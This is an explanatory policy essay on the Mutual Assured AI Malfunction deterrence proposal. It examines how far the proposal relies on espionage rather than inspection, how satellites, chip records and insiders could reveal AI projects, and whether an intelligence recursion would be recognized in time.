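# Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and its reliance on espionage rather than inspection

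## What Mutual Assured AI Malfunction proposes

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposal for how rival states could deter one another from racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Any state bidding for AI dominance would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, and this expectation is meant to hold it back. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) introduced the proposal in March of that year. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers. Their strategy combines deterrence with nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation means keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors. According to the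 Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, this covers tracking high-end chips and guarding model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Competitiveness ranges from military use of AI to making chips at home in case China invades Taiwan.

Dan Hendrycks and his coauthors were arguing partly against a 2024 proposal by others that the United States race to superintelligence in a crash program like the Manhattan Project and then dictate terms to everyone else. *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a 'Manhattan Project'* (Nolan, 2025), published when the paper came out, led with their warning that this could backfire. Hendrycks gave two reasons in a podcast interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025): the American lead over China had become too thin to rely on, and satellites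 would detect anyone building a trillion-dollar data center in the desert.

### Why a state would sabotage a rival

The argument starts with what one state could do to the others if it alone had superintelligence. Nuclear powers deter each other because each keeps weapons that could survive a first strike and be used to retaliate. In the interview, Hendrycks imagined AI that makes the oceans transparent enough to find nuclear submarines, or AI research that produces a working missile shield. Either would weaken a rival's ability to retaliate. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics by Hendrycks and Center for AI Safety researcher Adam Khoja, emphasizes pace more than any single weapon, arguing that the state with vastly better AI would keep fielding new breakthroughs faster than anyone else.

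A lead of a few months in ordinary AI would not do this. The critics Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney point out that the United States and China are probably only months apart, and question whether either could pull decisively ahead. The reply to them depends on what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, fully autonomous AI research and development in which many AIs design the next generation. They distinguish this from today's practice of using AI to assist human researchers.

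Hendrycks gives the example of a company with about 200 researchers that acquires an AI able to do world-class AI research. The company runs 100,000 copies, each working at 100 times human speed. In theory, this adds the labor of ten million researchers, or 50,000 times what the company had before. The real speedup would be smaller, possibly much smaller, because the supply of chips for running experiments would not grow with the number of researchers. But even a speedup far below 50,000-fold could turn a lead of months into one that a rival cannot close.

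A rival that builds superintelligence could use it against everyone else if it keeps control of the system, and would endanger everyone, including its own allies, if it loses control. Other states are threatened either way, so they don't have to work out which outcome is likelier. Promises would not help much either. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that Russia would take any comfort from American assurances of peaceful use. In the interview, Hendrycks does allow that states might tolerate a project that was more multilateral or clearly shared its benefits, though that would be "much later on."

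The threat also depends on sabotage being feasible, and Hendrycks and Khoja think it is, for now. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centers too large and hot to put underground easily, security at most labs is lax, and a powerful state could cut off the supply of chips. Defending against all of this would take a long time and slow the project down. So rivals have the motive and the means to stop a bid for dominance, and a state considering one ought to know that. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), an outside analysis of how the AI race might go, describes MAIM as a version of a "threat of sabotage" regime that may come about by default. The threat alone could be enough to make countries police themselves to avoid provoking others.

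It is less clear whether the world already works this way. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in their abstract that MAIM describes the position AI superpowers are in now. Two weeks after the launch, Hendrycks more cautiously told Frazier and colleagues that it described "where the world might be at later" and that China was probably not thinking in these terms yet. The difference matters because a threat cannot deter a government that has not noticed it. A reader commenting on the Center for AI Safety newsletter, crediting the writer Robert Wright, asked why America's adversaries were not already sabotaging its AI projects. Successful covert sabotage can look like bad luck, so the lack of known sabotage proves little, though it fits fairly well with governments not yet having taken superintelligence seriously.

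### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses on an escalation ladder, from mildest to most severe. The lowest rung is espionage, in which a state finds out what its rival is building. Above it are covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centers, and finally broader hostilities that reach beyond AI. They call any attack on an AI project a "maiming attack," whether it is covert sabotage or a missile strike. Espionage damages nothing, but the higher rungs depend on it because a state cannot disable a project it has not found.

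They do not expect states to need the upper rungs of the escalation ladder. In the interview, Hendrycks called physical strikes "pretty needless" given the milder options. The paper also advises building data centers away from cities. If states are going to threaten each other's AI infrastructure, Hendrycks would like as little of the damage as possible to fall on people living nearby.

The ladder also lets a state signal to its rival. A mild first response shows that the state objects and could go further. Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, and colleagues doubt that this would deter much. They argue that the threatened state would be about as badly off giving up its program as having it sabotaged, since it loses the program either way, so it might as well continue.

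Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a rival determined to press on. Threats tied to especially risky methods, such as an intelligence recursion, would push the rival toward safer ones. Hardening its data centers against attack would take money from its research. If it did so while refusing to negotiate, other states would recognize its intentions. This is a reasonable account of how threats could slow and steer a determined state, but it mostly leaves open whether they would stop it from trying. That depends on what the state would risk besides the program itself, chiefly the money already spent and a wider conflict.

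### Acting first instead of retaliating

Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that the acronym was largely an allusion to mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither side launches a nuclear attack because the other would destroy it in return. Under MAD the punishment follows the feared act, whereas under MAIM rivals disable an AI project before the feared capability exists, because they may be unable to afterwards. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to preempt Iran's nuclear program.

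Hendrycks and Khoja use the difference to answer several objections. Wildeford and Delaney had argued that retaliation would be unreliable under MAIM and that a victim might not know who had attacked it. Neither objection matters much if the purpose is to stop a project, because the project fails whether or not anyone can name the saboteur, and the prospect of failure is supposed to be the deterrent. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect less of MAIM than of MAD, which has helped to prevent nuclear war for decades. They want MAIM to hold off destabilizing projects for "some years," until states can move to an arrangement they can verify.

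But acting first depends more heavily on intelligence. Unlike a nuclear strike, which is hard to miss, an AI project on the verge of recursion may look much like any other large AI project, and a state that wants to stop it beforehand has to judge from outside how close it is. Rehman and colleagues worry about premature attacks based on poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the danger but attribute it to the race for superintelligence itself, which would frighten states into acting early with or without a theory of deterrence. They may well be right, but MAIM still relies on estimates that could be wrong, and a wrong estimate can lead to an attack on a harmless project.

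### Why the authors start from espionage

Hendrycks and colleagues consider an alternative to relying on espionage, a voluntary moratorium under which states would halt AI development either immediately or when their systems showed certain hazardous capabilities. They think it would fail. Armed forces often want those same capabilities. Without verification (agreed procedures for checking compliance), each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret and would continue too. And without some threat behind the treaty, a state that broke it would lose nothing.

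Hendrycks and Khoja argue against promises that nobody can check or enforce. They expect wary rivals to reject a halt unless there is already a robust way to detect and stop violations. This argument does not count against a moratorium with inspectors and penalties, and the later steps they propose lead roughly in that direction.

Espionage can start without a treaty or the other side's consent. Spying on a rival's technology is part of an intelligence agency's job even when the stakes are low. A standoff based on espionage could therefore exist before diplomats had agreed on a treaty, or even met to discuss one.

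Hendrycks and colleagues also describe four things states can do, which differ in whether the aim is to learn about a project or to disable it, and in whether a state acts alone or with others.

| | Alone | Jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about a project | Espionage | Verification |
| Disabling a project | Sabotage | Shared off-switches |

A shared off-switch is a shutdown mechanism that several states hold in common. The measures in the left-hand column come first because states can take them without anyone's permission, but each side has to guess what the other knows and is about to do. The measures in the right-hand column remove some of that guesswork, provided that the states can agree to set them up.

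The proposal calls for inspection so that states "need not rely on espionage alone," but press summaries have tended to leave this out. McKay's *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, for example, said that under the proposal, deterrence through sabotage was the only way to keep the race in check. Someone who read only that summary would take the proposal for an alternative to inspection.

### The minimal form and the more stable form

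Hendrycks and Khoja's September 2025 essay describes at least two versions of MAIM. The minimal version requires no new treaties. States watch each other through their intelligence services, prepare to sabotage projects that alarm them, and let this be known. More stable versions add verification and enforcement. The essay is plainer on this point than the original paper, and Khoja has recommended it as perhaps a better case for deterrence.

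Some of the stabilizing measures stop short of inspection. States can discuss which activities would provoke a response, and they can avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that look like preparation for a bid for dominance. The second measure is strange advice for a security paper, since it in effect asks states to remain somewhat vulnerable. It is also in some tension with the call to guard model weights. In the Frazier and colleagues interview, Hendrycks addressed this tension by aiming only to keep out thieves and terrorists. He gave up on security that could keep out a superpower because it would take many years to build and would make the standoff less stable.

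Other measures need cooperation, including checks on where chips are and AI-assisted inspection of data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja write that these "could eventually supplement" unilateral espionage and sabotage, which suggests that the spying would continue. They predict that governments will not rush into verification without a strong reason, and that the strain of upholding deterrence would supply one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* partly supports this. It says that better monitoring and verification, combined with limits on AI infrastructure that lengthen the time a state would need to break out, could make such a standoff more stable. That gives states a reason to want verification, but it is not evidence that they would agree to it.

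### Whether the authors advocate attacks

In an appendix of questions and answers, Hendrycks and colleagues deny calling for attacks on AI projects. They present MAIM as an account of how states would behave if a rival made a bid for dominance, and offer advice on making that situation less dangerous. The denial is fair, but their advice includes preparing for such attacks. Hendrycks said in the interview that it would make sense for the United States to spy better on foreign AI programs and to develop cyberattacks that would make its threat credible. Hendrycks and Khoja went further, writing that disruption "would clearly be warranted" if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were engineering the next generation on their own. They oppose attacking now but favor being able and willing to attack later, as a policy of deterrence normally involves.

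Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, reported in September that a former national security official wanted the United States to consider striking Chinese data centers before China reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is a loose term for AI that can do most of the intellectual work a person can. The official is not one of the paper's authors, and the suggestion skips to a step on the escalation ladder that Hendrycks had called needless.

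Wang, one of the three authors, is now Meta's AI chief. In *The Future is for Everyone*, Meta promises to deliver superintelligence to everyone. The company's position may not be Wang's own, but it is hard to reconcile with a strategy of deterring the development of superintelligence and keeping dangerous AI from spreading.

Schmidt was still discussing the malfunction framework, along with chip tracking, on a podcast in July 2025, according to notes on *Moonshots EP 183* (2025). In a public debate in March 2026 (American Museum of Natural History, *Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate Videos*, 2026), Schmidt named recursive self-improvement, which is similar to the paper's intelligence recursion, as a red line at which humanity would have to decide what to allow. Schmidt also said there was plenty of evidence that superintelligence could be contained. That claim somewhat weakens the concern that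 a rival could lose control of a superintelligence, but it doesn't address the danger of a rival that stays in control of one.

At a conference the same month, Schmidt said that recursive self-improvement was "not happening yet" and that no government could stop or control AI progress, according to a transcript from The Singju Post (2026). These remarks are compatible with MAIM, which requires only that a state be able to stop a single project. Sabotage might cripple one project in one country while the field as a whole carried on.

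## What satellites, spies and chip records can reveal about an AI project

Frontier AI takes so many chips and so much electricity and cooling that the largest projects are hard to hide. But a picture of a data center does not show whether its owner is running a chatbot for customers or preparing an intelligence recursion.

### Finding data centers from above

In a passage about chip smuggling, Hendrycks and colleagues write that undeclared data centers "can be easily detected via satellite imagery." They give no figures, but others have since tried to find data centers this way, including Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a public database of AI data centers. Its *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical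 substation.

Cooling is the most useful clue, because the power that chips draw ends up as heat. Analysts identify the type of cooling unit, count and measure its fans, and estimate how much heat it can remove. Two formulas then take them from a picture of a roof to a number of chips:

Power for computing = (capacity per cooling unit × number of units) ÷ cooling overhead

Number of chips = power for computing ÷ (power per chip × overhead for other equipment)

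The cooling overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies. Because some chips are faster than others, Epoch AI converts its results into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a site's performance.

The estimates are fairly accurate. Epoch AI's cooling model gave results between 77% and 118% of the other figures available for comparison, though the team had tuned the model partly on the same comparisons. Misreading the equipment causes bigger errors. Analysts once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

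The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds two cases. At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, Epoch AI's estimates ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300. In the United Arab Emirates, satellite images cast doubt on a developer's announcement. Khazna said in April 2025 that the steel structures of its 100-megawatt Ajman data center were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel seems to have neared completion only around August.

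Finding a site is harder. In November 2025, Epoch AI's database covered about 15% of the world's AI compute, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated its coverage at 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. This is fast progress for a nonprofit using public sources and commercial images, and an intelligence agency could surely do better.

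Epoch AI usually learns of a site from news, company announcements, social media or other databases, then checks satellite images. For example, a New York Times report led its analysts to Madison County, Mississippi, where they recognized Amazon's buildings by their resemblance to an Amazon site in Indiana. The Federation of American Scientists considers imagery poorly suited to identifying data centers from scratch. So the American record mostly shows that satellites are good at confirming tips, which is less reassuring when a rival government can keep those tips out of the news.

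Washington cares most about China's AI projects, but there is little public information about them. Globaia's *The Build-out* notes that only three of the 86 sites then in Epoch AI's data were Chinese, and attributes this to the limits of open sources. Public knowledge of a one-gigawatt site planned for the Chinese developer DeepSeek comes from people familiar with the project, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*.

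Satellite images have revealed a lot about one Chinese site, a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes how analysts followed it from the first land clearing in October 2023. They inferred that buildings were in use when they saw color smears on the spinning fans and vapor above the cooling towers. By August 2026 they estimated that the site had 170 megawatts of computing power and about 81,000 H100-equivalents. They still needed company disclosures and knowledge of the chip market to work out which chips were inside.

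According to Epoch AI, the largest known AI data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.475 million H100-equivalents and draws 1,246 megawatts. Huawei's campus therefore uses roughly two and a half times as much power per unit of compute. For now, less efficient chips probably make a Chinese project with a given amount of compute easier to spot.

### Small, buried and shared sites

Epoch AI warns that its data could be missing many sites under 100 megawatts, which together could hold a significant amount of compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a site can get before it blends in with ordinary buildings.

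| H100-equivalents | Power | What a satellite image shows |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Large cooling towers or chillers, unusual for a building this small |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites detect sites reliably above about 10 megawatts and poorly below that. This rests on a single image classifier, which found every sample site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. Classifying sites that someone has already located is also easier than searching a whole country. However, they note that intelligence agencies may have abilities that open research does not reflect. They think nobody can rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a government is actively hiding its work, though the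 upper end would be difficult to conceal.

Even 100,000 would be only about a fifteenth of Colossus 2. A state could hardly hide a project that relied on scale, but it might be able to hide one that used a better method on a modest cluster.

The biggest AI projects are becoming more conspicuous, as the power record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Smaller projects are becoming easier to hide, because the same computing performance takes less power each year. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that chips' performance per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year. At that rate, matching a cluster that needs 10 megawatts today would take less than 4 in two years.

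A state could also build its data centers underground, but Hendrycks and colleagues think this is impractical for the largest projects. Construction would take three to five times as long, the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars, and adding chips later would be very difficult. Rivals would also have years to sabotage the work. These are good reasons to doubt that anyone will build a data center like Colossus 2 underground, but they apply less to smaller sites, and they are more about the difficulty and expense of building than about whether rivals would detect the site.

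Scher and Thiergart caution that sensors that detect underground construction may not be able to distinguish a data center from anything else. Monitoring the power grid could help, but a hidden site might generate its own electricity. The reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, enough for a campus like Huawei's.

An analyst could locate a data center and estimate its power quite accurately without knowing whose model was training there. AI companies rent much of their compute from cloud providers, and Epoch AI finds that the arrangement at any given data center is often secret. Images taken during construction may show how many rows of racks a hall will hold. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that once the roof is on, ordinary satellite images cannot show the chips or what they are doing.

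### Following the chips

Another approach is to track chips from the point of sale, which Hendrycks and colleagues propose mainly to guard against rogue actors. Under their scheme, a seller of high-end chips would apply for a license naming the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers. Buyers with a good record might earn exemptions if they reported every resale or move.

Enforcement officers would visit data centers to compare the chips on site with the declared inventory, and tamper-evident cameras would help them confirm that no chips had left. They would also verify the disposal of chips that owners had declared broken or obsolete. The paper's example of smuggling is a facility in Singapore that buys chips legally and reroutes them to China.

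Chips could also help prove where they are. A computer at a known location sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within one millisecond means the chip is at most 150 kilometers away. Measurements from several such computers narrow down the area. Hendrycks and colleagues expect an accuracy of tens to hundreds of kilometers.

A location check would reveal that a chip had moved from Singapore to China, but not which of several data centers around Beijing had it or what it was computing. The check also depends on each chip's cryptographic key staying secret, because anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

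The visits and cameras would show more, but they are a form of inspection because American officers cannot count the chips in a Chinese data center unless China lets them in. This part of the proposal therefore goes beyond the minimal form of MAIM.

Researchers can still learn from sales records without anyone's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that researchers could trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. This gives only a very loose upper limit on the size of the largest secret cluster. Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't always reveal where they are. When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote, Epoch AI had identified the facilities housing only 15% of the chips.

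American records will probably reveal less about China as Chinese companies switch to domestic chips. Nvidia says it is "effectively foreclosed" from China's data center market, Tom's Hardware reports, and Bernstein analysts expect its share of Chinese AI chip sales to fall from 66% in 2024 to about 8% in the coming years. A Huawei chip made and installed in China need not appear in American license files, and Huawei has no reason to make its chips report their location to Washington.

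The United States has also let some plans for better records lapse. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify who was using their servers to train AI. A separate rule in January 2025 restricted where companies could store model weights. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, September 2026) calls both "effectively dead." The cloud proposal would have helped to show who was behind a training run, though neither measure would have tracked individual chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without such customer checks, Washington cannot know how China is using its compute.

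Regulators require Chinese customers to use Nvidia's H200 chip only inside China, Tom's Hardware reports, while Beijing has told its technology companies to keep Nvidia hardware mostly for their operations abroad. Even if every customer followed the China-only rule, an analyst would learn only which country the chips were in.

### Getting inside a laboratory

To learn what a project is for, a state needs access to its staff or its computers. Hendrycks and colleagues think such access is easy to get at most AI companies. They say a spy needs only an unpatched flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, a workplace messaging program. They add that to keep out a superpower, most American AI companies would have to remove Chinese nationals, who make up at least a tenth of their researchers, and that this would seriously set back their own work.

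*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), likewise concludes that AI data centers "are not on track to be secure against advanced nation-state threats." IAPS consulted 21 experts in cyber and hardware security. Attackers could infer encryption keys from a chip's electromagnetic emissions, or tamper with cables and cooling systems before installation.

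Shah and Feldman describe a simpler method, renting a rack near the target's. More than 90% of public data centers lease space to several companies at once, and a tenant or maintenance worker could plant a device near another company's servers. The same access could let a spy steal model weights.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold saw some signs that Western security was improving but still called it "shockingly lax." The weaknesses that Shah and Feldman described a year later suggest that any improvement has been uneven.

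This mainly concerns Western companies. Arnold expects Chinese laboratories to be much harder to penetrate because of their close ties to a government that faces few restrictions on domestic surveillance. Arnold cites no attempts to penetrate them, but the reasoning is plausible. If Arnold is right, Beijing can watch American projects more closely than Washington can watch Chinese ones, and the threat of sabotage would restrain the United States more than China.

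Chinese companies partly make up for this by releasing many of their models openly, so anyone can study them. But an open release includes only what a company has finished and decided to share.

Human sources may become more important on both sides. Mulligan (2026) argues in *Espionage in Our AI Future* that AI will make technical spying cheap for everyone and fill the results with fakes. If a country generated ten fake phone calls for every real one worth intercepting, eavesdropping could become useless, but a human source might know which calls had taken place. A laboratory could also fake internal messages about slow progress, and Arnold expects states to spread false information that understates how far they have come.

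Mulligan, a former CIA case officer writing in the agency's own journal, can be expected to show some enthusiasm for human spies, but acknowledges the difficulties of using them. AI-equipped cameras and drones make it harder to meet a source unobserved, and a dishonest source can use a chatbot to invent convincing secrets. Many case officers would not recognize valuable technical information about AI. However, some AI researchers are worried about their own work, which could make them willing to talk.

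Mulligan's claim is about the value of each additional human report, and accepts that there may be fewer of them. Fewer reports would be a problem for a state that needs a source inside one particular Chinese laboratory.

### Judging an AI by its compute

If insiders are hard to recruit, it would help to be able to infer an AI's capability from the size of its cluster. Hendrycks and colleagues report a correlation of over 95% between the compute used for a model and its performance on standard benchmarks, and say the underlying trends have held across fifteen orders of magnitude of compute. They use this to argue that export controls would hold back rogue actors. It is strong evidence for that claim, because a group with a thousandth of the compute will almost certainly have a worse model.

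Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) requires comparing rivals whose compute may differ by only a factor of two or ten. Across many orders of magnitude, training compute can correlate very strongly with capability even if two models trained with the same compute differ a great deal. An outside observer also sees a site's total capacity and has to guess how much of it went into any one model.

Arnold objects that better algorithms, new model architectures and more efficient learning from data can matter as much as chips. The example is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek built it with considerably less money and much less infrastructure than leading American models required, and its developers gave part of the credit to better algorithms. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. The Cipher Brief,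 which Arnold quotes, took this as a sign that American intelligence had not given adequate warning. The officials may have missed a warning, but that would leave a state relying on MAIM no better off.

Outsiders still struggle to reconstruct how DeepSeek works, even though it is one of the most closely watched companies in China. In April 2026, the company released a preview of its V4 model, which anyone could read about, and said it had optimized the model for Huawei's chips. Reuters later reported that Huawei chips had done some of the training. In August, Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* used a leaked investor transcript, technical papers and supply-chain data to try to work out how much of it they had done.

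Compute is still worth watching. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, calls a large training run a "reasonably visible industrial event" that can leave evidence before the model is finished. But Daley does not expect compute to remain a good measure of capability. Training methods keep getting more efficient, and a model can gain new abilities by spending more compute on each answer, without a new training run to detect. An intelligence recursion, which runs many copies of one AI, could also look much like serving customers from the outside.

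Developers can also spread the work out. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models, some with several sites, and doubts that either side's intelligence services can track so many. Splitting a single training run between companies or countries creates what Daley calls an accounting and attribution problem. Each site might look unremarkable, and an analyst would have to discover that the sites were working together before adding up their compute.

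DeepSeek announced R1, but a laboratory could keep a comparable breakthrough secret. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI already had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. A rival that judged the two companies by their products would underestimate them, and would probably need a source inside to find out by how much.

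## Whether a dangerous project would be recognized in time

Even with a source inside a rival's laboratory, a state has to know what it is looking for. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors halting the development of the most advanced AI, lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the red line, the activity that would trigger a response:

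- The rival cannot do what the state fears without crossing the line.
- The state can monitor the line.
- The state can communicate the line clearly.

The other four concern whether the state can carry out its threat, whether it is willing to, whether the rival would lose more than it gained, and whether the rival's leaders respond to the prospect of loss at all.

Abecassis illustrates the framework with Taiwan. Washington is deliberately vague about what it would do if China invaded, but both sides know that a large-scale attack would cross the line. An invasion would also be hard to mistake for anything else.

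### An intelligence recursion as a red line

Hendrycks's usual example of a red line is an intelligence recursion, which a post quoted by Abecassis describes as "a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research." The post calls this the most credible path to superintelligence. Human researchers might also get there by directing increasingly capable AI assistants, but that would presumably be slower and leave rivals more time. A recursion therefore meets fairly well the requirement that nobody can reach the feared outcome without crossing the red line.

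Companies already let AIs write software on their own, and one of them could move the same AIs to AI research with little visible preparation. Abecassis argues that a state that waits for this shift before acting would be reacting as late as it possibly could. It would need to monitor its rival more closely and respond faster than seems practical.

A developer could also cross the line gradually. Suppose AIs do a third of a company's research one year, two-thirds the next and nearly all of it the year after. No single month stands out as the one in which a rival should have acted. Abecassis calls this "salami slicing", as do Wildeford and Delaney in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, because each step is too small to fight over. The word "fully" in the definition makes this tactic easier, because a company could keep a few people signing off on the AIs' decisions and truthfully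 say that its research was not fully autonomous.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that most frontier AI companies are planning for a recursion. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that because AI can eventually help make smarter AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage." Developers already use AI to assist their researchers, so a foreign spy who discovered that a laboratory's newest model was helping to build the next one would be seeing normal practice.

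A state could instead set its threshold at the abilities that make a recursion possible. Abecassis doubts that this would be much easier. Developers improve many abilities at once, so a model built to be the best at programming will probably also be better at AI research, even if its developers don't intend it. They cannot reliably predict how good the next model will be even at a narrow task such as finding software flaws. A model can also keep gaining abilities after its main training run, through further training and software that lets it use tools and work on long tasks. A spy who stole accurate test results for a model in March might therefore not know what it could do by June.

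Wildeford and Delaney contrast AI projects with missile launches. Nuclear powers tolerate each other's missiles but respond to a launch, which they can detect in time and trace to its origin. For countries outside the official nuclear club, building a bomb at all is what prompts a response, and Wildeford and Delaney consider that fairly visible too. Rivals could watch an AI project advance and still be unsure how threatening it was.

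### Whether the line has to be precise

Hendrycks expects a recursion to be discernible. If it is, the evidence would probably come from people working on the project. Researchers would surely notice if they no longer ran the experiments, and one of them might tell someone. According to Arnold, the original paper includes the professional activities of AI scientists among the things worth observing. But to someone outside the building, the computers could appear to be serving customers.

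Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that deterrence needs precise lines announced in advance. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody has specified how destructive, yet no rival has taken down the power grid. Laws also constrain people despite using vague words like "reasonable." Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threat tied to something as vague as "AGI" would not work. They would start with ambiguous lines and clarify them through continuing talks about specific developments. If the talks failed, an early, limited act of sabotage could show the rival that it had gone too far.

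The comparison with a power grid only partly holds. States may be unsure how much damage to a grid would bring retaliation, but they can tell when the power is out. A state might not know whether a rival's intelligence recursion was happening at all. Courts can apply a vague standard such as "reasonable" partly because they hear evidence after the event and can order people to produce it. Hendrycks and Khoja have a decent answer to the problem of communicating a line, but a government that had discussed where the line lies would still need a way to know when its rival had crossed it.

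The talks are at an early stage. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME op-ed arguing for MAIM, says that the United States must make its position on rivals' destabilizing projects clear. According to Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, AI was among the topics for Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September 2026. That gives the two governments an occasion to discuss red lines, but putting AI on the agenda falls far short of agreeing on what a dangerous project is. Wildeford and Delaney add that Washington might hear a Chinese threat and take it for a bluff.

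### How much time a recursion would leave

Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals "plenty of time to disrupt" it. Abecassis reports that others find it plausible that a recursion would move too quickly for anyone to identify and respond to. Hendrycks and Khoja describe this worry as a recursion that takes days to weeks. Arnold cites a still faster possibility, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "fast takeoff" of minutes, hours or days.

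A delay in noticing matters more when research speeds up. Suppose a recursion makes research ten times faster, and a rival's intelligence agencies need three months to spot it, check their evidence and convince their government. In those three months, the project makes 30 months of progress at the ordinary pace. If the project began six months ahead, roughly the American lead that Wildeford and Delaney describe, and its rival continued at the ordinary pace, the lead would grow to 33 months (6 + 30 − 3).

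A tenfold speedup is not an extreme assumption by the industry's standards. Hendrycks and Khoja quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on the possibility of doing a decade's research in a year, or in a month. The first would be a tenfold speedup and the second a 120-fold one. At the faster rate, 30 years of ordinary progress would occur during three months of intelligence work.

The "months to years" in the reply covers very different situations. If a recursion takes three years, an intelligence service that needs three months to recognize it has time to correct a mistake. If it takes four months, the same service leaves its government about four weeks to decide and act.

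Deciding how to respond to a dangerous project could be slow. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises at RAND, an American policy research institute, about how the United States should respond to the development of AGI. The participants' advice depended on how much time they thought was available. Those who believed that the first country to build AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures and, with them, many of the chances to catch an intelligence error.

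Sabotage may take more than one attempt. A developer that discovers tampering in a training run can go back to the last good copy of the model. Abecassis describes two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which teams playing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects. The projects slowed down, but Abecassis had yet to see spying, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halt AI development. Abecassis notes that the sample of games is small. If these games are any guide, a state would have to recognize the danger early enough to disrupt the project repeatedly.

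Arnold questions whether espionage could give warning in time, because a laboratory might make a breakthrough and deploy it, or lose control of it, before its rivals clearly understood what had happened. A single model, DeepSeek-R1, caught American officials by surprise. During a recursion, several advances of that size could arrive before analysts understood the first.

In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that much of the danger comes from a long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives, which increases the risk of miscalculation. If she is right, a slow approach to AGI would give spies more time to find out what is happening, but it would also give governments more chances to misread what the spies find.

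### Why most alarms could be false

Arnold describes two ways analysts could misjudge whether a project is dangerous. In a false positive, American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is rushing to build superintelligence, when it is only preparing a national cloud computing service. In a false negative, they miss a powerful new model architecture and do nothing.

An example with invented numbers shows why false positives could be so common. Suppose a rival has 20 large AI projects, one of which is dangerous. Intelligence flags 90% of dangerous projects and 10% of harmless ones, which would be a very good record given the difficulties described above. On average, it flags 0.9 dangerous projects and 1.9 harmless ones (10% of 19). If inspection found just as many dangerous projects but cut the false alarm rate to 1%, it would flag an average of only 0.19 harmless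 ones.

| Invented figures for 20 projects | Intelligence alone | With inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous projects flagged, on average | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Harmless projects flagged, on average | 1.9 | 0.19 |
| Chance that a flagged project is dangerous | 32% | 83% |

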